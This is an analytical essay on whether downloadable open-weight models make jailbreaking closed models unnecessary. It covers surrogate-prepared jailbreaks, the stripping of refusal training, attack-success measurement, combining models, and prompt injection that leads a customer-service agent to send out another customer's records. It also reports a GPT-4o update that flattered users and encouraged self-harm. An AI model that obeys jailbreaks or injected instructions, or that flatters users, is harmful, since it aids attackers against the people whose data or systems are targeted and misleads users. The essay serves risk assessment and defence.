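# When open-weight models make jailbreaking closed models unnecessary

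## Two routes to harmful help from an AI model

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with breaking into a hospital's network or making a pathogen more dangerous. Someone who wants that help anyway has two options. They can jailbreak a commercial model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which means tricking it into answering despite its maker's precautions. Or they can download a copy of a published model from which someone has removed the precautions, and just ask. A good enough downloaded model could make jailbreaking unnecessary, but whether it does depends on a few easily confused things, starting with what a developer gives away when it publishes a model.

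### Open and closed models

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model text and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve its output. Nearly everything the model can do ends up in them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the training data or the developer's involvement.

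An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and pipeline. This hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run the model.

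The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Users send text to the model and get text back through a website, an app or a programming interface (an API) run by the developer or a licensed host, such as a cloud company.

Some arrangements fall between closed and open release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places release options on a spectrum, from models that a company uses only internally to releases that include weights, data and code, and treats publishing the weights as the important dividing line. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, moved along this spectrum when it released GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to the framework, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and published the weights last, so it could have changed course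 at any point before that final step.

Developers and users have good reasons to want open weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lists several in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An organisation can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or discontinue. Some safety research also needs the weights. Attackers get the same privacy and freedom to adapt the model.

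### Safeguards inside the model and around it

"Safeguards" can mean anything that limits misuse. One kind is part of the model itself. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and that tendency is stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned.

The other safeguards are in the service that delivers the model. Filters (often called classifiers) are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. The developer of a closed model can also monitor use of the service for patterns of abuse, and control who has an account through identity checks and bans. Because the developer controls the running model, it can also replace the model with a new version or withdraw it.

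Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used several of these controls in June 2026. It released a model named Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government, which had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, placed export controls on it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, as Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) also reported. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and limit the damage from them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access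 to Fable 5* (2026).

A developer that has published its weights can do almost none of this. The table sets out what becomes of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Travels with every copy, but users can train it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software | Users can leave them off |
| Monitoring | The developer's servers | The developer cannot see private copies in use |
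| Identity checks and bans | The account system | Private copies need no account |
| Updates | The developer's servers | Reach only the users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | The developer's servers | Existing copies keep working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it could not reach the copies people already had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review,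 also describes open-weight releases as irreversible. A developer can, however, always open a closed model later.

That leaves refusal training as the main safeguard still in place after release, and it is weak. AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily, and the safeguards on the recent open-weight models it tested barely hindered its testers. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough additional training on enough data, so developers can at most make this burdensome. Attackers don't each have to do this themselves, because one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and share the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards.

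Developers can also keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is more durable than refusal training, which only changes which requests the model answers and leaves its capabilities in place.

### Jailbreaks and surrogates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. It works through what the user types or uploads and doesn't change the model's weights, so people who have only an account can use it. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which produce behaviour that was probably harmless anyway, from narrow ones, which unlock a single harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

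No developer's model is immune to jailbreaking. The *International AI Safety Report*, in a November 2025 update, said that models were getting better at resisting attacks, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The best-defended models are now harder to jailbreak than that figure suggests. Testers inside and outside Anthropic spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expects someone will eventually find one.

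People can also jailbreak open-weight models, so they may not need to alter the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tried. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, and the comparison favors Anthropic's models. But the GLM-5.3 results fit AISI's experience with other open-weight models.

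An attacker can also use an open-weight model, called a surrogate, to prepare attacks that they then try on a closed model. Attackers can see only a closed model's answers, and its developer may be watching for attacks. They can examine the inner workings of a downloaded model and practise on it for as long as they like. In 2023, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues showed that attacks prepared on open-weight models could also work on closed ones, including ChatGPT, with varying success.

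An attacker might use the same downloaded open-weight model to get past a closed model's safeguards, or to do the harmful task directly, without the closed model.

### One attacker, one task

Take a criminal who wants working code to exploit a flaw in some piece of business software, and who cannot write it unaided.

A criminal who uses a closed model first has to open an account, which may require a payment method or an identity check. The model may then refuse the request. If the criminal rewords it or uses a jailbreak prepared on a surrogate model, the model may comply, but a filter may still block the answer. Even if the answer gets through, the developer may keep a record of the exchange, and a reviewer can later close the account. The developer can also fix the vulnerability, so the jailbreak may stop working before the criminal has finished. In return, the criminal gets to use what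 may be the most capable model on the market.

To use an open-weight model, the criminal first has to find a stripped copy, or strip one, and then find somewhere to run it. The second step can be hard. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, notes that this is too large for home hardware. The article treats this as a logistical obstacle, because anyone able to run such a model could offer a stripped version to others as a paid service. Using that service would again involve an account and a host who might keep logs. A criminal who runs the model on private hardware avoids both, and faces no filter and no provider who can cut off access. They can ask as often as they like, and no later repair by the developer will reach their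 copy, but they can't get help beyond the ability of the model they downloaded.

When does the open-weight route make the jailbreak pointless? It does so when a successful jailbreak would leave this attacker no better off, on this task, than the open-weight model already does. For that to hold, three claims have to be true together:

1. The open-weight model is capable enough for the task.
2. Its safeguards come off cheaply, and the model still works well afterwards.
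3. The closed model would add nothing that the attacker has a use for.

Capability has to be judged task by task. In mid-2026, AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones on its cyber tests. A lag of that size might rule them out for a task that only the newest models can do, but make no difference for a routine one. *Guardrails Under Test* found that two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests, but it also warns that stripping can make a model measurably less capable.

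The claim that the closed model adds nothing is the hardest of the three to establish, because an open-weight model can be good enough for a task and still be worse than the closed one. If the open-weight model produces the criminal's working code after two days of failed attempts and the closed model can do it in an hour, the criminal still has reason to put some effort into jailbreaking the closed model.

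The Fable 5 affair provided a small test of that claim. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that the jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. By those results, the jailbreak gave its user only what was already available elsewhere. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks partly on how much they add to what users can do with existing tools, including weaker AI models. The company was defending its own product when it ran these tests, and they covered one modest set of flaws. It also says that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was better at finding and exploiting software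 flaws than any other model at the time. A jailbreak that reached those abilities would have given an attacker capabilities that no open-weight model then offered.

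## When an open model is a good enough substitute

The weaker models that matched the jailbroken Fable 5 did so on one modest set of flaws, and a general ranking can't show where else they would have matched it. For example, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as well on a cybersecurity index kept by the research group Epoch AI as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. But the index averages many tests, so an attacker can't learn from it whether GLM-5.3 can break into a particular company's network.

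### Good enough for whom

An open-weight model is a good enough substitute for a given person and task if jailbreaking a closed model would not noticeably raise that person's chance of success, or the harm they could do, beyond what the open model already allows. What counts as noticeable is a matter of judgement, and even a small rise matters when the harm is a mass-casualty attack.

Whether an open model is a good enough substitute depends partly on who is using it. Tse and colleagues sort those who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to well-resourced actors with the money, data and computing power of a model developer. Zhang instead uses six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An expert can spot and fix a wrong step in a model's answer, while a novice would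 follow it and fail, so a flawed open model may be enough for an expert but not for a novice. But an expert may already know everything the open model has to offer, in which case only the strongest closed model would add anything.

Equally capable models may not be interchangeable. Several AI companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines when this would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers would have to know that the competitor's model exists and can do the job, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a person who has only heard of ChatGPT will try to jailbreak ChatGPT,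 however good the alternatives are. Williams and colleagues expect switching to be hardest from a closed model to an open one, which may need more computing power and more setup.

### Thresholds and degrees

Some tasks have a threshold below which help is worthless. Exploit code that almost gives an attacker control of a machine, for example, is no use to an attacker who can't finish it. Tse and colleagues use the term "bottleneck capabilities" for those whose presence or absence most directly determines whether a harm can happen. An open model that falls below the threshold is no substitute for a closed one, while a model well above it is close to a perfect substitute.

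In other tasks, better help leads to more harm. Suppose 2% of recipients fall for a fraudulent letter written by an open model and 3% fall for one written by a closed model. A fraudster who sends 100,000 letters would get 2,000 victims with the open model and 3,000 with the closed one, so he still has a reason to jailbreak the closed model even though the open one works.

Many jobs involve both thresholds and matters of degree. Breaking into a network requires meeting a series of thresholds, while the number of networks someone can break into in a month is a matter of degree. Thresholds can also change. When a company fixes flaws in its software, the software becomes harder to attack, and an open model that was good enough last month may no longer be.

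### How far repeated attempts go

A model that usually fails may still clear a threshold if the attacker keeps trying. In a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the open model Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed model did so in 7 of 10 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

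If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of failing all *n* attempts and a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once. Ten open attempts with a 10% success rate give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two closed attempts with a 70% success rate give 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The open model needs 23 attempts to match that.

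An attacker willing to make enough attempts can therefore skip the jailbreak. Whether 23 open attempts are easier than two closed ones depends on the price of each attempt and on how much work the jailbreak takes. A jailbreaker should also expect a lower success rate than the closed model's 70%, because the testers had switched off system-level safeguards that the public version has. If a jailbreak lasted through a whole attack only one time in seven, the closed model's success rate would drop from 70% to 10%, the same as the open model's.

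The calculation is wrong when attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose "1 in 10" is an average over many networks, and the open model always gets into a tenth of them and never into the rest. An attacker with a single target then has a 10% chance, whether they try once or a hundred times. Real cases probably fall between this and full independence. A model that lacks necessary knowledge fails every time, but one that made an unlucky choice early on may do better on the next run.

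UK AISI and CAISI ran all ten attempts on the same network, so their result is some evidence about repeated attempts, but ten is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of either 1% or 30% could have succeeded once in ten attempts. In ten further attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher rate.

Failed attempts can also alert the target, but the simulated network had no defenders, and the testers set no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm. Suppose half of all failures alert the target, which then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the open model's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. The same formula gives 82% for the closed model.

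| Conditions | Open model (1 in 10) | Closed model (7 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent attempts, failures cost nothing | 65% | Over 99% |
| Ten attempts on one target, which the model can either always or never break into | 10% | 70% |
| Unlimited independent attempts, half of failures end the attack | 18% | 82% |
| Every failure ends the attack | 10% | 70% |

Repeated attempts also help only users who can recognise a success. A user can run exploit code to see whether it works, but may have no way of telling which of 23 different answers to a technical question is the correct one.

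### A letter, an intrusion and an exploit

Phishing emails are the easiest case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the harmful part of a phishing email is the page it links to, which the model has no access to. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. In their small tests, the language models of early 2024 could already write persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people.

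Any recent open-weight model can therefore write the letter. Success at this task is a matter of degree, so a closed model's better prose might still bring in more victims. But a closed model will also write the letter when asked, so the fraudster gains nothing from jailbreaking it.

Whether an open model is good enough for a long intrusion depends on the target. A criminal gang looking for any poorly defended company can move on to another after each failure, so a success rate of 1 in 10 may be enough, though a jailbroken closed model would get it into more companies in the same time. If an attacker wants one particular, closely watched network, most attempts with the open model would fail and some of the failures would alert the target, so a working jailbreak would be very valuable. UK AISI and CAISI limit their conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended systems, which it can attack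 by itself when someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network.

Later results leave the same question open. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That is enough information for the gang, but the attacker with a single target needs to know how often the model succeeds, which this count doesn't show.

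The last case is an exploit that only closed models can complete. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall because the test also counts progress through the intermediate stages of an exploit. That partial progress was no use to an attacker who needed full control and couldn't finish the exploit themselves. More attempts were unlikely to help, since Kimi K3 had never succeeded, so this attacker had a good reason to jailbreak a closed model.

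That reason weakened within about ten weeks. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Any claim about what "only closed models" can do therefore needs a date, though GLM-5.3 may not be able to build every exploit that a closed model can.

### Using both models

An attacker can also use an open model together with a closed one, rather than as a substitute for it. The attacker might give the open model the parts of a job that the closed model would refuse, and give the closed model the difficult parts that look harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) tested such combinations on several kinds of misuse, including hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts. The combinations produced harmful results at much higher rates than either model did alone, and the stronger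 model never had to write anything malicious.

A jailbreak is less valuable when an attacker can combine an open model with the help a closed model gives without one. It is worth attempting only if it would give the attacker more than that combination does. Even when a good open model makes the jailbreak unnecessary, the attacker still has a use for the closed model.

Refusal training does little against such combinations because the closed model receives no request it should refuse. Monitoring may work better. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst reviewing an account's hundreds of requests has far more information than a model judging them one at a time. But the analyst would still see only the harmless-looking part of the job.

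### What marginal risk compares

Asking what a model adds to what people can already do is the idea behind marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term for the extra risk of misuse that open models bring, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. To assess it for one kind of misuse, they propose six steps:

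1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven existing studies against this list and found six incomplete. They also assessed the marginal risk in two examples themselves. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find.

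The first judgement is now dated. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for flaws with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They expected marginal risk to change as models improved. Open models can now build complete exploits, which is a good reason to assess that risk again.

Kapoor and colleagues ask what open models add when closed models are already available. Whether a jailbreak is worthwhile depends instead on what a jailbroken closed model adds to the open models people already have. Both comparisons have to account for the closed model's actual safeguards. These can fail, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safer.

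Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at harmful biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI compared these copies with other open-weight models, to see what the release would add, and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. This version of o3 represented the most that someone could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking parts.

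Overall, the altered gpt-oss performed worse than the unrestricted o3, so an attacker could still have gained something by jailbreaking o3 at that time. In biology, the altered gpt-oss matched or slightly beat the best open-weight models. But OpenAI had not given those models the same harmful training, so gpt-oss's lead may have been smaller than it looked.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Every new model can seem to add little risk over the second baseline while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much risk they will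 tolerate. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare.

If open models can already do nearly everything an attacker wants, jailbreaking a closed model adds little risk. This comparison is easy to misread because its baseline includes the risk from open models. Total risk may still be high, possibly because of the open models.

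### When the closed system is the target

An open model can substitute for a closed one only if the attacker wants help and doesn't mind where it comes from. Some attackers want something that only one system has. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions by itself, to answer customers' emails and look up their records. An attacker who tricks the agent into sending another customer's records gets data that no downloadable model contains.

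An attacker can attempt this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a separate problem from misuse. Developers have made some progress on it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that such attacks were succeeding less often.

Attackers will still have a reason to use these attacks as open-weight models improve, because even a perfect copy of the agent's model would lack the customer records and the permission to look them up. This is also true if the company built its agent on an open-weight model, since the attacker can download the weights but not the company's database. An open-weight model can help this attacker only as a surrogate for developing attacks to use on the agent.

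## What a surrogate is worth to an attacker

An attacker who wants customer records could gain a lot from a surrogate. A criminal who wants exploit code may gain much less, because the surrogate they would practise on might be able to write the code itself. A short formula lets us compare the two cases.

### The formula

Suppose an attacker is going to try jailbreaking a closed model in any case, and will fall back on an open-weight model without safeguards if that fails. Whether a surrogate is worth the trouble depends on five quantities:

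- Vc, the value to the attacker of the closed model's help
- Vo, the value of the best open model's help
- p0, the chance of getting past the closed model's safeguards without a surrogate
- p1, the chance of getting past them with a surrogate
- k, the added cost of using the surrogate, in the same units as Vc and Vo

The attacker always has at least Vo. A successful jailbreak improves on that by Vc − Vo if the closed model is better, and by nothing if it isn't. Without a surrogate, the attacker can therefore expect Vo + p0 × max(Vc − Vo, 0), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. With a surrogate, they can expect Vo + p1 × max(Vc − Vo, 0) − k. The surrogate's worth is the difference between the two:

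**(p1 − p0) × max(Vc − Vo, 0) − k**

The first part, p1 − p0, is the surrogate uplift. The second, Vc − Vo, is the closed model's residual capability, measured by its value to this attacker. Because the formula multiplies them, a surrogate that greatly improves the odds of a jailbreak is still worthless if the closed model is no more useful to the attacker than the open one.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works. In this example, a surrogate raises the chance of a successful jailbreak from 5% to 20%, the closed model's help is worth 100, and using the surrogate costs 2.

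| Value of the open model's help | Residual capability | Gain from the surrogate before cost | Gain after cost | Attacker's expected total with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 94 |
| 40 | 60 | 9 | 7 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

The surrogate has the same effect on the jailbreak in every row, but its value before cost is 20 times higher in the last row than in the first. Once the open model's help is worth more than about 87, the surrogate is worth less than it costs. The attacker who wants customer records is in the last row because an open model can't supply them. An attacker whose open model almost finishes an exploit is also in the last row if they can't finish it themselves.

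The last column shows that a low figure for the surrogate does not necessarily mean the attacker poses little danger. The attacker in the first row wastes effort on the surrogate but is by far the most dangerous of the three, because the open model already provides nearly everything they want.

Residual capability also varies by task for the same two models. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that, according to Z.AI's figures, GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% at turning them into working attacks.

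### Why a high success rate can mean little

Jailbreak researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack got an answer they counted as a success. For attacks prepared on a surrogate, this rate estimates p1. It contains no information about the other four quantities, including how much better the closed model's help is than the open model's.

Suppose the closed model's help is worth 100 to an attacker and the open model's help is worth 95. Before costs, a surrogate that raises the chance of a jailbreak from 5% to 90% gains the attacker 0.85 × 5, or 4.25. If the open model's help is worth only 40, a surrogate that raises the chance from 5% to just 20% gains 0.15 × 60, or 9. The first surrogate adds less than half as much as the second, even though its 90% success rate would look more alarming.

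The success rate may not even be a good estimate of p1, because researchers count successes differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack translated requests into languages rare in training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time if any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time if another AI model had to judge the answer specific and convincing. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

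A jailbreak can also produce a real answer that is worse than the model's usual work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Checking whether bomb instructions are correct takes expertise, so they made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbroke the models, and checked the answers. Among the jailbreaks that got past the refusals, some left accuracy almost intact, while others cut it by as much as 92%.

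This "jailbreak tax" lowers Vc in the formula, but it seems to be shrinking as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

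If value fell in proportion to accuracy, a 7.7% tax would reduce the closed model's help from 100 to 92.3. For an attacker whose open model is worth 40, the gain from the surrogate would drop only from 9 to 7.8. But an attacker whose open model is worth 95 would get better help from that model than from the jailbroken one. The tax on a strong closed model therefore matters most when open models are nearly as good.

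The loss from jailbreaking may also matter for long jobs. In a preliminary experiment in which Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task rather than answer questions, Zhu and colleagues found that some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. At that rate the closed model's help would be worth 60, and the gain for the attacker whose open model is worth 40 would fall to 3, barely more than the surrogate's cost.

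### A better surrogate may leave less to gain

The uplift in the table was fixed at 15 percentage points, regardless of how capable the open model was. In reality, a more capable open model might help an attacker prepare better jailbreaks. It would then raise the uplift while reducing the residual capability, so the surrogate's overall worth could rise or fall.

Suppose the uplift is proportional to Vo/Vc, the open model's value as a fraction of the closed model's. If *r* is this fraction and *c* is a constant, the uplift is *c* × *r* and the residual capability is Vc × (1 − *r*). The gain before cost is their product:

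**c × Vc × r × (1 − r)**

This is zero when the open model is useless (*r* = 0), because it is then useless as a surrogate too. It is also zero when the two models are equally good (*r* = 1), because there is nothing left to gain. It peaks halfway between, at *r* = ½. Setting *c* at 0.375, which keeps the uplift at 15 points for an open model worth 40, gives these figures:

| Value of the open model's help | Uplift (percentage points) | Residual capability | Gain before cost |
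|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 80 | 6 |
| 40 | 15 | 60 | 9 |
| 50 | 18.75 | 50 | 9.4 |
| 80 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| 95 | 35.6 | 5 | 1.8 |

On these numbers, progress in open models would first make surrogates more valuable, then less valuable. But this assumes, for simplicity, that uplift is proportional to *r*. If uplift rose with the square of *r*, the peak would move to two thirds. If uplift didn't depend on the open model's capability, the gain would fall steadily as open models improved.

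Recent studies find that both capability and similarity affect whether attacks succeed on another model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found across more than 600 pairs of models that more capable models write more successful attacks, and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacking model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found across 20 open-weight models that a jailbreak transfers better if it works strongly on the first model and the two models represent text in similar ways. If similarity matters a great deal, a fairly weak open model could be a good surrogate for a closed model that still offers an attacker much more capability.

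Whatever drives the uplift, a surrogate cannot raise the chance of success by more than 100 percentage points, so its gain before cost cannot exceed the residual capability. When the open model is worth 95, even a perfect surrogate adds less than 5.

### Getting caught

The formula doesn't account for the risk of detection. Attackers may lose their accounts if the developer sees their failed attempts, but practising on a surrogate hides most of those failures. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), attacks prepared using a surrogate, without any contact with the target model, succeeded on the target for 15% of harmful requests within ten tries.

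This privacy is valuable even if the surrogate doesn't make the jailbreak more likely to work. Suppose getting caught would be a loss of 10 for the attacker, and a surrogate lowers the chance of it from 50% to 20%. The attacker's expected loss falls by 3, which is more than the surrogate's cost of 2.

However, the surrogate only saves something for an attacker who would otherwise have taken the risk without it. An attacker with an open model worth 95 can expect to gain 0.25 from an unaided jailbreak (5% of 5) and to lose 5 from the chance of getting caught. They would do better to leave the closed model alone, with or without the surrogate.

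An attacker with an open model worth 40 wouldn't attempt the jailbreak without the surrogate, because they would expect to gain 3 and lose 5. With it, they would expect to gain 12, lose 2 for the surrogate and lose 2 from the chance of getting caught, leaving them 8 better off. The formula assumes the attacker would attempt the jailbreak anyway, so it leaves out attackers who would try only with a surrogate.

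### Models that only vetted users can reach

A surrogate can help an attacker write a better prompt, but the attacker still needs access to a model to send it to. Developers now reserve some of their least restricted models for vetted users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that let security professionals use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer filters. The generally available versions block most cybersecurity work. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

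If an attacker can't get an account for one of these models, p0 and p1 are both zero for that model, and the surrogate is worth nothing against it. Vc should then be the value of the best closed model the attacker can reach. That value may not be much lower, because the public and restricted versions can share the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. A thorough enough jailbreak of the public version could give the attacker much of what vetting was meant to withhold.

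Vetting can also fail without a jailbreak, and attackers who get access that way don't need a surrogate. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026, outsiders used information from a data breach to access the restricted Mythos model.

### Other ways past the safeguards

Every method that works without a surrogate raises p0, leaving fewer failures for a surrogate to turn into successes. In the original example, 95 of every 100 attempts fail without a surrogate, and using one turns 15 of those failures, or about 16%, into successes. Suppose the attacker has another method that works half the time without a surrogate. If adding the surrogate turns the same 16% of the remaining 50 failures into successes, the uplift falls from 15 points to about 8. For the attacker with an open model worth 40, the gain before cost falls from 9 to 4.7.

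Skilled attackers may already have methods that work without a surrogate. Zhu and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that works directly against a closed model's filters. It got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filters on three Claude models, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. If an attacker's overall success rate were also 92%, a surrogate could raise it by at most 8 percentage points. An attacker without the skill to use the technique would have a lower success rate without a surrogate (p0) and so more to gain from one, if they could use it.

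Repeated tries also raise p0. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small, old open-weight model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. For half of the requests, their stricter judge rated at least one answer as harmful. Newer models with filters should resist better, but the result shows why p0 and p1 have to be measured over the same number of tries. An attack that works 5% of the time on each independent try has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten. A researcher who compared one try without a surrogate to ten tries with one could easily credit the surrogate with an improvement that came from the extra tries.

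An attacker who can split a job between an open model and a closed one, as in the tests by Jones and colleagues, may not need to defeat the safeguards. This attacker's fallback is the value of the combination, which may be well above Vo. If the open model alone is worth 40 but the combination is worth 70, the surrogate's gain before cost drops from 9 to 4.5.

### What a study of surrogate attacks has to measure

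The formula gives the attacker's gain, but the harm a surrogate adds depends on the same comparison between closed and open models. A study that reports only how often attacks carry over can show a developer that its safeguards are vulnerable. To show that this vulnerability makes anyone less safe, researchers also have to find out whether the jailbroken closed model gives better help than open-weight models do.

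Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, according to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available, or substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. A jailbreak's rating can therefore change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a software flaw that would have been very valuable to an attacker before it became public. A jailbreak that finds the flaw now adds nothing, because ordinary scanning tools and existing models can find it too.

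People disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that it is hard to describe a bypass as anything but serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware.

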